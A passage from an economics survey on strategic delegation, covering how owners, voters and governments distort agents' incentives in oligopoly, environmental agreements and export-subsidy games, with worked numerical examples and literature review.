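A separate literature, mostly about the environment, covers helpful actions that are substitutes. When one country cuts its emissions, every country benefits. If the damage from a further ton grows with the total already emitted, one country's cuts also make the next ton less harmful, so other countries have less reason to cut. Voters who care about the climate can exploit this by electing a politician who cares less than they do, because the other country will have to cut more when that politician cuts little.

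*International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005) models elected governments that negotiate an environmental agreement. In the model, voters have reason to support candidates less green than themselves. In the extreme case, where pollution affects the whole globe equally, the winning politicians pay no attention to the environment and the agreement they sign achieves nothing. Voters can be better off if their governments cannot negotiate at all, because they may then elect greener politicians.

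Negotiation makes the problem worse because a country can gain by sending a delegate who would do little without an agreement. Arvaniti and Habla (2020) explain in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* that such a delegate has little to gain from reaching an agreement, so the other side has to contribute more. Every country has this incentive, so countries are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

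Arvaniti and Habla also show that the bleakest result, that agreements achieve nothing, depends on Buchholz and colleagues' assumption that each ton of abatement costs the same as the last. If each further ton costs more, which is more realistic for the climate, similar countries send delegates who still place some value on the environment, and total emissions are lower with talks than without them. The prediction that voters choose less green delegates is fairly robust. One country can still lose from negotiating a shared carbon market, because each side picks its delegate partly to influence who pays whom.

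The distortion doesn't require negotiations. In *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2016), two governments each appoint an agent who decides, without bargaining, how many emission permits to issue at home. Each government chooses an agent who cares less about climate damage than the government does, because the other country responds to extra permits by issuing fewer. But if damage rises in proportion to emissions, one country's best number of permits doesn't depend on the other's. The slope r is then zero, and each government appoints an agent who cares about climate damage as much as it does.

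That changes if the two countries let firms trade permits across the border. A country that issues more permits can now sell them abroad, and its extra permits lower the price the other country gets. Permits become substitutes even when damage is proportional, and each government wants a less green agent to become the seller. If the countries are identical, neither ends up selling permits, and emissions are higher than if the markets had stayed separate. Habla and Winkler offer this as a reason so few governments had linked their carbon markets.

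They cite Miguel Arias Cañete as an example of such an appointment. He became the European Union's climate commissioner in 2014, and his family had been involved in the oil industry. They read the choice as a strong signal to other countries. It may have been, but politicians also get jobs like this for domestic reasons, and the appointment would have looked the same from abroad whatever the reason.

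Environmental efforts can also be complements. If two countries share a river and either can poison it with mercury, one country's clean-up is worth little unless the other cleans up too. *Strategic Voting on Environmental Policy Making* (Nishimura and Terai, 2010) models the whole range from substitutes to complements. Environmental quality is G = (g₁^q + g₂^q)^(1/q), where g₁ and g₂ are the two countries' spending and q measures how easily one country's effort replaces the other's. At q = 1 the efforts are perfect substitutes. As q falls without limit, the model approaches a "weakest link", in which environmental quality depends only on the smaller effort.

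In a symmetric equilibrium, the delegate's concern for the environment is (2 − 2q)/(2 − q) times the voter's. Suppose voters would do best if each country spent 100. Voters who represented themselves would spend 50, because each ignores the benefit to the other country. With delegates, the outcome depends on q:

| How the efforts combine | Delegate's concern relative to the voter's | Spending per country |
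|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (q = ½) | 67% | 33 |
| Neither (q close to 0) | 100% | 50 |
| Complements (q = −1) | 133% | 67 |
| Weakest link (q falling without limit) | 200% | 100 |

In the weakest-link case, delegation solves the free-rider problem completely, even though neither voter is trying to help the other country. A voter who elects a greener politician knows that the other country will match the extra effort in full. Nishimura and Terai suggest that this is why countries kept to the Helsinki Protocol, a treaty on sulphur emissions, and some went beyond it. The treaty is weak evidence for this explanation, because countries that wanted to cut sulphur for their own sake would have kept to it too.

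The direction of the distortion can also depend on the policy instrument. In *Strategic Voting for Noncooperative Environmental Policies in Open Economies*, Hattori (2010) found that when firms compete on price, voters elect politicians who are greener than themselves if the policy will be a pollution tax, but less green than themselves if it will be an emission standard.

### Large distortions, unequal rivals and odd demand curves

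The proof of the sign rule covers only the first small step, so the shortcut h × d is somewhat inaccurate about the size of the effect. In the quantity example, it predicts a loss of $80 per firm, but the true loss is $112. In the price example, it predicts a gain of $73 per firm, but the true gain is $66.

With strategic complements, mutual delegation reliably raises both owners' profits, even when the firms differ. If the rival's manager is dovish, an owner who keeps a loyal manager already earns more than under direct play, so any contract the owner prefers to a loyal one must be better still. This argument holds for distortions of any size, provided both reaction functions slope up. If firm 2's unit cost in the price example is $55 instead of $40, mutual delegation raises firm 1's profit from $1,764 to $1,823 and firm 2's from $1,089 to $1,145.

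A loss is less certain with substitutes because the rival's hawkish agent hurts the principal but the principal's own hawkish agent helps. The harm is larger between equals, but a firm with much lower costs than its rival can gain overall, as it did in the quantity game. Nishimura and Terai found a more unequal outcome when two countries' efforts are perfect substitutes: one country elects a politician who ignores the environment, and the other elects one who shares its voters' views. In their model, total clean-up is then the same as if both countries had represented themselves, but one country pays for all of it. The slope in that case is exactly −1, which is outside the range the proof covers.

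Unequal principals may distort in opposite directions. Altamirano Cabrera (2008) modelled two unequal countries that sign an environmental agreement without side payments, and found that voters in one country elect a government greener than themselves, while voters in the other elect one less green than themselves. The agreement still cuts emissions more than no cooperation would.

Something similar can happen between firms that choose quantities if the demand curve isn't a straight line, because their quantities are then not always substitutes. *Multimarket Oligopoly* gives the example of demand with a constant elasticity, where a 1 per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage, ε. Differentiating shows that a firm's reaction function then slopes up if its market share exceeds ε/(1 + ε). For two equal firms, this requires ε to be below 1, which means that buyers respond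 little to price. For unequal firms, the condition can hold for one and not the other.

Suppose ε is 2 and the firms' unit costs are $50 and $70. The price is $80 and the cheaper firm has three quarters of the market, which is above the two-thirds threshold. If the small firm expands, the large one expands too, so the small firm's owner wants a dovish manager. If the large firm expands, the small one cuts back, so the large firm's owner wants a hawkish manager. Small distortions in these directions always benefit the large firm, while the small one may gain or lose. Applying the rule to a real industry therefore requires knowing how each firm responds to the other, not just whether they choose prices or quantities. The contract also matters, because pay that depends on the rival's profit can change the slope of a manager's reaction function instead of just shifting it.

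Finally, the rule assumes that the rival stays in the market. *Multimarket Oligopoly* contrasts the marginal profits of established competitors with the total profits of firms that are still deciding whether to enter. A potential entrant looks at its total profit, which a hawkish manager lowers under either kind of competition. In the price example, a manager with a profit weight of 0.7 would leave a loyal rival with $1,475. If the rival needed $1,500 to cover its fixed costs, it would stay out, and the owner would gain the whole market with the same contract that lost $68 against an established competitor.

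## How the form of the agent's contract changes the outcome

Bonuses for sales or output leave the slope of a manager's reaction function unchanged, so the rival's owner can still induce the manager to cut output. Other contracts make this harder. Quantity-setting firms still lose when both owners use these other contracts, but they lose less than they do with sales or output bonuses.

### Market-share and relative-performance pay

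Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn (2007), in *A note on strategic delegation*, studied managers who earn a bonus on their firm's market share as well as on its profit. Ritz analysed the same contract independently. Such a manager overproduces to gain share, but each extra unit adds less share than the one before. Against a rival who makes 20 units, going from 20 to 21 adds about 1.2 percentage points, while going from 40 to 41 adds about half a point. Each unit cut therefore loses more share when the firm is making less, so the manager is reluctant to cut back when the rival expands.

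Relative-performance pay depends on both the firm's own profit and its rival's. Salas Fumas (1992) introduced it to the delegation literature in *Relative performance evaluation of management*. Besides using it strategically, owners can use it to filter out luck that affects the whole industry, such as a rise in fuel prices, when judging a manager. Salas Fumas examined the trade-off between these two uses.

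If the weight on the rival's profit is negative, the manager gains when the rival's profit falls. Each extra unit the manager produces lowers the price by a dollar, so the rival loses a dollar on every unit it sells, and its total loss is larger the more it sells. When the rival expands, the manager therefore has a reason to produce more, which partly offsets the usual reason to cut back.

In the running example (a price of $100 minus total output, and a unit cost of $40), the contracts compare as follows when both owners use the same one (money in dollars, rounded):

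| Pay depends on profit and | Manager's cut when the rival adds a unit | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else (direct play) | 0.50 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| sales or output | 0.50 | 24 | 52 | 288 |
| market share | 0.41 | 23.2 | 53.6 | 315 |
| the rival's profit (weight −⅓) | 0.33 | 22.5 | 55 | 337.5 |

The last three rows come from one formula. Let s be the slope of the rival manager's reaction function, which is negative here. If firm 1 makes one more unit, total output rises by only 1 + s, so owner 1 wants output to grow until p − c = b(1 + s)q₁. When the two firms are alike, this gives

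q = (a − c)/b(3 + s).

Nothing else about the contract appears in it. If s were zero, owners could not provoke a response, and each firm would make 20 units, as in direct play.

In *On the impact of managerial bonus systems on firm profit*, Jansen, van Lier and Van Witteloostuijn (2009) compared all four kinds of pay in markets like this one with two or three firms, and relative-performance pay did best in every case. In *Endogenous managerial incentive contracts in a differentiated duopoly, with and without commitment*, however, Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis (2010) found that owners prefer market-share pay when the products are moderately close substitutes. A reply, *Managerial bonus systems in a differentiated duopoly* (2012), argues that relative-performance pay does best however close the products are.

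Both sides of that dispute need to assume that each owner knows the rival's type of contract in advance. An owner facing a given rival manager is choosing a point on that manager's reaction function, and any contract that gets the owner's own manager to that point earns the same profit. A stiffer manager therefore raises the owner's profit only if the rival's owner knows which type of contract is coming and distorts less because of it. Ritz adds an earlier stage in which owners commit to a type of contract before they settle the details. In the running example, an owner who commits to market-share pay against a rival on sales pay earns about $346 and the rival about $270, so both prefer market-share pay whatever the other does. Without that earlier stage, Manasakis and colleagues found that every type is a best response to the rival's choice, so the ranking is little help in predicting which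 contract owners would pick.

Relative-performance pay, the last row of the table, has a range of equilibria when two firms sell identical products, as Chirco, Colombo and Scrimitore (2009) explain in *Competition and the Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. In the example, the firms always make 45 units in total, but the split can be anything from 22.5 each to 30 and 15. At the uneven extreme, one manager maximises the difference between the two firms' profits and makes 30 units whatever the rival does. The other owner therefore gains nothing by distorting its own manager's incentives and keeps a loyal manager. The profits are $450 and $225, the same as for a leader and a follower. The range disappears once there are three firms.

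### When price and quantity competition end in the same place

Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, found that relative-performance pay can remove the difference between price and quantity competition. If demand is linear, unit costs are constant and owners can put any weight on the rival's profit, the firms arrive at the same prices and quantities whether both managers set prices, both set quantities, or one sets a price and the other a quantity.

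Take a market in which each firm sells 1 − (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price) and production costs nothing:

| | Price | Units per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct play in prices | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Both delegate, in prices or quantities | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| Direct play in quantities | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.480 |

Without delegation, firms compete harder when they set prices than when they set quantities. A manager who takes the rival's price as fixed expects a price cut to win customers from the rival, but one who takes the rival's quantity as fixed expects the rival to lower its price enough to sell that quantity, so a price cut looks less attractive.

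The owners correct for this in opposite directions. In the price game, each puts a weight of +⅓ on the rival's profit. A manager who cuts the price now loses a third of whatever the rival loses, and so cuts less. In the quantity game, the weight is −0.2, which makes the manager produce more. Both games end at a profit of 0.469, which is about 2 per cent less than direct play yields in quantities and about 5 per cent more than it yields in prices.

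The reason is geometric. Draw a graph with firm 1's output on one axis and firm 2's on the other. In the quantity game, a rival that makes nothing earns nothing, whatever manager 1 does. The weight on the rival's profit is then irrelevant, and manager 1 makes 0.75 units under every contract. Changing the weight swings the manager's reaction line around that point. In the price game, the line swings around a different point, the one where the rival charges only its unit cost and so again earns nothing. Only one straight line passes through both points, so it is the only behaviour that an owner can produce in both games. Here it is

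q₁ = 0.75 − 0.2q₂.

In the price game, manager 1 follows the rule p₁ = 0.5 + p₂/3. Rewriting that rule in terms of quantities gives the same line.

Each owner wants this line when the other firm's manager follows the matching one. Suppose manager 2 follows q₂ = 0.75 − 0.2q₁. Owner 1 can pick any point along that line. Firm 1 earns nothing at one end, where it sells nothing, or at the other, where it sells 1.25 units at a price of zero. Its profit between the two ends is a parabola, so the best point is halfway, at 0.625 units. The two managers' lines cross at their midpoints, so each owner is at the best point on the other manager's line.

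This argument holds only if contracts can change the line's slope. Pay based on profit and sales only shifts the line sideways, which is why, according to Miller and Pazgal, the equivalence fails in Fershtman and Judd's model. If the owners in the example used output bonuses, quantity-setting firms would earn 0.465 each and price-setting firms 0.463, both below 0.469.

### Paying a manager for the rival's success

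Kao, Menezes and Quiggin (2014), in *Delegation and the choice of strategic variable in oligopoly games*, point out that "relative performance" is an odd name for a contract that rewards a manager when a competitor does well. Such contracts take firms part of the way to a cartel without any agreement between them. Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, argue that a positive weight on the rival's performance works like a stake in the rival company and deserves the attention of competition authorities.

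In the example above, a cartel would charge 1 and each firm would earn 0.5. Delegation closes 44 per cent of the gap between the profit under direct price competition and the cartel profit, compared with a third for output bonuses. Delbono and Lambertini also ask how patient price-setting owners without managers would have to be to sustain the same prices by threatening to compete if anyone cheats. By their formula, owners here would need to value next period's profit at only about 14 per cent of this period's, so in this market the contracts achieve little that repeated dealings couldn't.

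The result depends on owners being able to put a positive weight on the rival's profit. If contracts could only penalise the agent for the rival's profit, price-setting owners would do best to leave the weight at zero. They would stay at 0.444, and the equivalence with quantity competition would disappear.

Kopel and Lambertini (2012), in *On the (non) existence of a price equilibrium in delegation games*, had earlier objected that the price equilibrium doesn't exist, because each firm gains by undercutting. In the example, if the rival charges 0.75, an owner would like to charge 0.6875 and earn 0.473. Owners do gain by deviating in this way, but they also do under other delegation contracts. In the running quantity example, an owner whose rival makes 24 units would like to make 18 and earn $324 instead of $288. The theory assumes that owners can't quietly rewrite the contract once the rival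 has committed. The objection is stronger when the products are identical, because the formulas for the price game then break down, and I would not rely on the equivalence there.

### When one firm supplies the other

The standard pattern reverses when one firm makes an essential input and also sells it to its rival, as telephone and railway companies often do. *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing* (Fanti and Scrimitore, 2017) models such a market with two firms. Both owners still choose to distort their agents' incentives, but both firms gain when they compete on quantity and lose when they compete on price.

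Suppose a firm's price is $100, minus $1 for each unit it sells and 50 cents for each unit its rival sells, and that the input is the only cost the rival has to pay. Fanti and Scrimitore's formulas then give these profits (in dollars):

| | Supplier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, direct play | 2,845 | 190 |
| Quantities, both distort | 2,885 | 205 |
| Prices, direct play | 2,904 | 248 |
| Prices, both distort | 2,889 | 209 |

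The supplier's margin on the input explains the result. Under direct play in quantities, each unit the rival sells brings the supplier about $49 for the input and costs it about $23 by lowering the price of the supplier's own product. The supplier therefore wants its rival to sell more, and its owner chooses a dovish manager to make room. The rival's owner chooses a hawkish manager, as in the standard model, but here this helps the supplier. Under price competition, the supplier's owner wants a manager who cuts prices so that the rival will cut its price too and buy more of the input. The rival's owner wants a manager who keeps prices up, and each distortion hurts the other side.

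The sign rule still works if it allows for this difference between the firms. Let h₁ and h₂ be the effects on principals 1 and 2 of a rival's extra output or higher price. Principal 2 distorts in the direction of h₂ × r, which changes principal 1's payoff in the direction of h₁ × h₂ × r. Here h₁ and h₂ have opposite signs, so principal 1's payoff changes in the direction of −r instead of r. Fanti and Scrimitore also assume that the supplier sets the input price before the owners write their contracts, and they leave open what happens if the supplier can set it afterwards.

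### What owners are able to write down

The formula for the running example, q = (a − c)/b(3 + s), shows how much the choice of contract affects profits. Suppose owners could give their managers any straight reaction line. If each manager matched nine tenths of any increase in the rival's output, each firm would make about 15.4 units and earn almost exactly the cartel's $450, because an owner who expanded would set off a nearly equal expansion by the rival. If each manager instead cut output by nine tenths of a unit for every unit the rival added, owners would raise output so much that each firm earned only $82.

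Miller and Pazgal prove more generally that if demand is linear and owners fully control the slope and position of their managers' reaction lines, any outcome with positive prices and quantities can be an equilibrium. Owners can get that control by putting separate weights on their own firm's revenue and the rival's. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) reached a more hopeful result for the principals in *Observable Contracts*. If everyone knows the contracts, owners can write them to make any Pareto-optimal outcome (one that can't be improved for one principal without hurting another) the only equilibrium.

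How tightly an owner controls an agent can also depend on the cost of monitoring. In Kao and colleagues' model, owners decide how far their dealers may discount to reach a sales target. Holding dealers to a fixed quantity softens competition, but the owner must then check that they report their revenue honestly. In one of the paper's examples, raising the cost of monitoring roughly threefold cuts the market price from 0.20 to 0.11 and each firm's profit from 0.050 to 0.017. The owners spend about as much on monitoring as before, so almost all of the lost profit is due to fiercer competition.

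How much principals lose in a delegation race depends on which objectives they can write into a contract and enforce. In the running example, owners who can reward only sales or output lose 28 per cent of their profit, while those who can also penalise the rival's profit lose about 16 per cent if they split the market evenly. With still richer contracts, owners could avoid the loss altogether or do worse, and the theory no longer predicts which.

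## When a rival cannot see or trust the contract

So far, every manager has known the other's contract and expected it to stay in force. A sales bonus works only under those conditions, because a rival has no reason to cut back in response to a contract it doesn't know about or doesn't believe in.

### A secret sales bonus

In the running quantity example, an owner who gets a manager to ignore $15 of the $40 unit cost earns $450 instead of $400, because the rival sees the contract and cuts its output from 20 units to 15. If the owner signs the same contract in secret, the rival expects a loyal manager and makes 20 units. The distorted manager makes 27.5, the price falls to $52.50, and the owner earns about $344, or $56 less than with a loyal manager.

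When contracts are hidden, an owner has to take the rival's output as given, and the best manager against a given output is a loyal one. Suppose everyone expects the usual race, with both managers making 24 units. One owner can secretly hire a loyal manager, who makes 18 and raises the firm's profit from $288 to $324. The other owner has the same incentive, so a rival who expected a hawkish contract would be wrong. The only expectation consistent with both owners' incentives is 20 units each.

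Secrecy therefore saves quantity-setting owners $112 each by keeping them out of the trap, but price-setting owners lose the $66 each that they gained in the earlier example. When contracts are hidden, a price-setting owner who expects the rival to charge $83.64 can make about $7 more by using a loyal manager, who charges $80.91. Both owners reason this way, so both prices fall back to $80.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, established the general result that hidden contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged. This holds if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that both have the same preferences over income and effort.

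Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. A contract term that exists only to motivate the agent or share risk can then commit the agent as a side effect. Suppose owners in some industry can't audit their managers' costs and have to pay them on sales. A rival who has never seen a particular manager's contract can still work out that it rewards sales, and that the owner can't secretly replace it with something better. The rival cuts back, although the owner had no strategic purpose. The audit problem determines the size of the distortion, which may therefore be larger or smaller than a strategic owner would want.

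### Hidden contracts and threats

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, accept that Katz's result creates severe difficulties for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas. In those models, the agents act at the same time. Koçkesen and Ok point out that outsiders can't see most real contracts, but they find that a hidden contract can still help a principal whose agent acts after seeing what the other side does.

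In the main example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. The responder can instead hire an agent. A tough contract pays the agent only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, while a weak contract pays the agent for accepting either. The proposer knows there is an agent but can't see the contract.

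This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires no one, because a proposer who met an agent would think there was at least a one-in-five chance that the contract was weak, which is enough to make the low offer worth trying. In the other, the responder hires a tough agent and gets $5. Koçkesen and Ok consider the equilibrium with the agent more reasonable. Hiring costs money, and nobody would pay an agent to do what they would have done themselves, so the proposer should infer from the agent's presence that the contract is tough.

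This works because the tough agent never has to turn down $1. Once the proposer has offered $5, the agent accepts, as the responder wants, so the responder has no reason to have secretly written a different contract. A hidden contract can thus support a threat that nobody expects to be carried out. In the quantity game, however, the manager with distorted incentives does overproduce, and the owner would secretly change the contract to prevent it.

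The result requires that only the responder can delegate, that the proposer can see whether the responder has done so, that the agent's fee and the cost of contracting total less than the $4 gained by delegating, and that nobody can change the contract once play has begun. Even then, delegation is only a possible outcome unless one accepts the argument about what the agent's presence reveals. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential games in which both sides can sign contracts.

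Koçkesen and Ok apply the idea to a market in which one firm chooses its output before the other. The leader already has the advantage, and only the follower delegates. In the running example, without delegation, the leader makes 30 units and the follower makes 15 and earns $225. If the follower's agent had orders to flood the market whenever the leader made more than 20, and the leader correctly inferred those orders, both would make 20 and the follower would earn $400.

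### When the rival sees imperfectly

Rivals often have some idea of each other's contracts, perhaps from former employees or recruiters. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what a rival observes can completely remove the principal's advantage.

His model is about a leader's action, but it applies to contracts too, because a lone distorting owner earns a leader's profit. Suppose that in the running example the leader can make 30 or 20 units and the follower can make 15 or 20 (the leader's profit comes first, in dollars):

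| | Follower makes 15 | Follower makes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader makes 30** | 450 / 225 | 300 / 200 |
| **Leader makes 20** | 500 / 375 | 400 / 400 |

If the follower can see the leader's output, the leader produces 30 units and the follower produces 15. The result changes if the follower sees only a report of that output, and the report is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader produces 30 will treat a report of 20 as an error and still produce 15. But a leader who knows this will produce 20 and earn $500, so the follower can't be certain of 30. If the follower is instead certain of 20, it ignores the report and produces 20, and the leader does best by producing 20 too. This is the Cournot outcome, and it is the only one left, even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

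The argument holds only if any report can occur whatever the leader does. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, add that the follower must have a single best reply to each of the leader's actions and that the players must not randomise.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected to the ban on randomising. If players can mix their choices, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the leader's outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader makes 30 units 99 per cent of the time and 20 the rest. A report of 20 is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower is willing to respond either way. If it makes 15 units after about 49 per cent of such reports, the leader has no reason to prefer either output. The leader earns about $449, almost as much as with perfect observation.

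Van Damme and Hurkens also give a theory of equilibrium selection that picks this outcome over the Cournot one. That choice is debatable, because in the Cournot equilibrium each player strictly loses by doing anything else, whereas in the mixed equilibrium the leader has no positive reason to randomise in the right proportions. But Huck and Müller's laboratory subjects ended up close to the leader's outcome once they had some experience.

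In a delegation race, each side makes a commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger studied games with several leaders and followers in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996). They found that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when commitments are observed with a little noise. If a race has only one such outcome, this suggests that a little noise leaves the outcome roughly unchanged.

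The cost of observing a commitment may matter more than errors in observing it. *The Fragility of Commitment* considers followers who can observe the leader's action perfectly but must pay a small fee to do so. In many standard games, including the paper's examples of quantity and price competition, payoffs are then the same as if the action were hidden. A follower who is sure what it would see has no reason to pay, and if it doesn't look, the leader can't influence it by committing. The value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational, and it can return if followers choose how accurate a report to buy. For the second case, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of moving first in a contest. Whether a rival would pay to study another firm's bonus plan therefore matters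 for the theory, even when the plan is available to anyone who asks.

### Tearing up the contract

A rival can see a contract and still not trust it. Suppose only one owner distorts its manager's incentives. It announces the $15 distortion, and the rival believes it and sets its own output at 15 units. The owner's manager is about to make 30 units, but the owner would now prefer 22.5, which would raise profit from $450 to about $506. The owner and the manager can secretly replace the contract with an honest one and share the extra $56. A rival that expects this won't cut its output to 15, so the owner gains nothing from the announcement.

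Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that courts don't typically interfere when both parties agree to replace an old contract. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts, which can be renegotiated, with capital investment, since a firm can't easily undo a factory. It lists the models of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas among those that ignore renegotiation.

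Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, analyzed an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The contract would commit the firm to high output if the competitor entered. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both be better off with lower output. If they have the same information, they will renegotiate. The competitor knows this, so the contract does not deter it from entering.

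The result changes if the firm or the workers know something that the other side doesn't. Dewatripont showed that excessive output can survive renegotiation in this case, because a cut in output may give the informed side a reason to misrepresent what it knows. For example, if only the firm knows how strong demand is, its workers may be unable to tell an honest request to cut output and wages from an attempt to underpay them. Private information normally makes contracts work worse, but here it can help the firm and its workers by keeping them from undoing their commitment.

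Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, found another obstacle to renegotiation: one party to the contract may not see what the rival has done. For instance, a seller may know that an agent has sold an item but not the price. In their version of the bargaining game, the responder signs a contract with an outsider that makes rejecting a low offer worthwhile. If a low offer arrives, the responder and the outsider could both gain by changing the contract. But the outsider can't see the offer and suspects that it was high and the responder just wants to pay less. The outsider therefore refuses, and the threat to reject a low offer remains credible. In another of their examples, however, renegotiation destroys the commitment even though the outsider knows just as little.

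In these examples, one side responds to the other. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1995 model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard in which agents act simultaneously. Principals announce contracts and may secretly renegotiate them, and their agents later receive private information. Whether the announcement has any effect depends on whether the actions are substitutes or complements and whether they help or harm the rival. These two features also determine the direction of the distortion in the sign rule.

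A cost of changing the contract can also be enough to make it credible. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, a responder with a tough agent would gain $1 by changing the contract after a low offer. If a new contract costs at least $1, the threat to reject the offer remains credible. In the quantity example, a new contract would have to cost at least about $56 for a lone distorter, and $36 for each owner when both distort.

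### Fixed orders and uncertainty

Even with visible and permanent contracts, a race isn't the only possible result. Fershtman and Judd acknowledged that if nothing is uncertain, owners can reach the ordinary Cournot outcome with contracts that fix output. Suppose one owner's manager has a binding order to make exactly 20 units. The other owner's contract can't get that manager to cut back, so the other owner does best by making 20 too, and can fix that output in the same way. Each owner then earns $400, compared with $288 when both distort.

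Flexible contracts are worth having because demand is uncertain. Suppose the price at which demand falls to zero is equally likely to be $80 or $120, and only the managers find out which before production begins. If both owners fix output at 20, each earns $400 on average. If one owner instead lets a loyal manager choose, the manager makes 10 units when demand is weak and 30 when it is strong, and that owner earns $500 on average. The other owner has the same reason to switch. But once both managers can adjust to demand, they can also adjust to each other, and the delegation race starts again. Both owners distort their managers' incentives by $12 and earn about $332 on average, less than the $400 they would have earned with fixed orders or the $444 with flexible, loyal managers.

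Fershtman and Judd also found that uncertainty about costs reduces the distortion if the two firms' costs are uncorrelated. A manager with a profit weight of 0.7 treats a $10 rise in the unit cost as a $7 rise, so the firm adjusts its output too little when its costs change. Suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be $20 or $60, independently of the other's, and both managers learn both costs before choosing output. The equilibrium profit weight then rises from 0.7 to about 0.83, and the average distortion falls from $12 to less than $7.

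That reduction depends on the form of the contract. A manager who receives a bonus for each unit sold still takes any cost change fully into account, so the equilibrium distortion in this example would stay at $12 however much costs varied.

### What to check in a real case

Before treating a distorted objective as part of a delegation race, one can check four things, whether the agent is a manager or, as a later section considers, an AI system:

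- **Is it visible?** The rival has to know the agent's objective, or be able to infer it from something like an industry-wide audit problem. Occasional errors may not matter much, but a rival that doesn't bother to look won't respond.
- **Will it last?** The objective has to remain in force until the agent acts. An annual bonus plan is little use as a commitment if the owner can revise it before the firm sets its output.
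- **Is it costly to reverse?** Changing the objective has to cost more than the principal and agent would gain from doing so after the rival has responded, unless something else, such as private information, prevents them from agreeing.
- **Can the rival still respond?** A rival that has already fixed its output, or given its manager a binding order, won't change course however aggressive the agent is.

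## Governments that subsidise or tax their exporters

Governments are better placed than owners to gain by distorting an agent's incentives. An owner can usually rewrite a manager's contract in private, but a government normally has to subsidise its exporters through a law or a budget, which foreign firms can read and which takes time to change. Economists call the study of such policies strategic trade policy.

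Brander and Spencer built the central model in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1984; journal version 1985) to explain why governments subsidise exports at all. In a competitive industry, an export subsidy just lets foreigners buy the country's goods more cheaply, and a country large enough to affect the world price would do better to tax its exports.

### A subsidy as a lower perceived cost

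The model has two exporting countries with one firm each. The firms make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each government announces a subsidy per unit, and the firms then choose their quantities, knowing both subsidies. Each government is a principal, and its country's firm is its agent.

A firm that receives a subsidy of s on each unit maximises

(p − c)q + sq = (p − (c − s))q.

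The subsidy affects output just as a manager's bonus of s per unit does, by lowering the firm's perceived cost to c − s. The government counts the firm's profit as a gain to the country and the subsidy as a cost to taxpayers. The subsidy therefore cancels out, which leaves (p − c)q, the same amount an owner cares about. The rest of the algebra is the same as in the Cournot delegation race.

In the running example (a price of $100 minus total output, and a unit cost of $40), a government acting alone does best with a subsidy of $15 a unit, the same as a lone owner's distortion. Its firm then makes 30 units instead of 20, the foreign firm cuts its output to 15, and the price falls from $60 to $55. The country loses $5 on each of the 20 units it was already selling, or $100, but earns $15 on each of the ten extra units, or $150. In a competitive industry, the price would equal the cost of the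 last unit, so the extra sales would earn no profit to offset the lower price.

Brander and Spencer prove more generally that when only one government subsidises, the best subsidy puts its firm in the position of a Stackelberg leader, provided the reaction functions slope down. The country gains because the subsidy makes a foreign rival produce less. A firm with a world monopoly already chooses the output that is best for its country, so a subsidy would only make it produce too much.

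When both governments subsidise, each pays $12 a unit and each country ends up with $288 (all figures in dollars):

| | No subsidies | One government pays 15 a unit | Both pay 12 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to taxpayers in a subsidising country | – | 450 | 288 |
| Subsidised firm's profit, with the subsidy | – | 900 | 576 |
| Subsidising country's net gain | – | 450 | 288 |
| Unsubsidised country's profit | 400 | 225 | – |

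Like the owners, the countries each act in their own interest and all end up worse off. Their best joint policy would be to tax exports by $15 a unit, which would give each country the cartel profit of $450.

Each firm, however, earns $176 more than it would without subsidies, although its country is $112 worse off. Buyers in the importing country gain too, because they get 48 units at $52 each instead of 40 at $60.

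Brander and Spencer also consider an importing government that responds with a tariff to take part of the exporters' profits. In the example, if only the importer acts, it charges $15 a unit and collects $450, and each exporting country earns $225. If all three governments act, each exporting government pays a subsidy of about $8.57 a unit and the tariff rises to about $17.14. The importer then collects about $588 and each exporting country nets only $147, because the subsidies mostly increase the amount that the importer can tax.

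### The case for taxing exports

Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, showed that whether a government should subsidise its exporters depends on how the firms compete. In their model, the best policy for a government with one exporter depends on the difference between how the exporter expects foreign firms to respond to it and how they actually respond.

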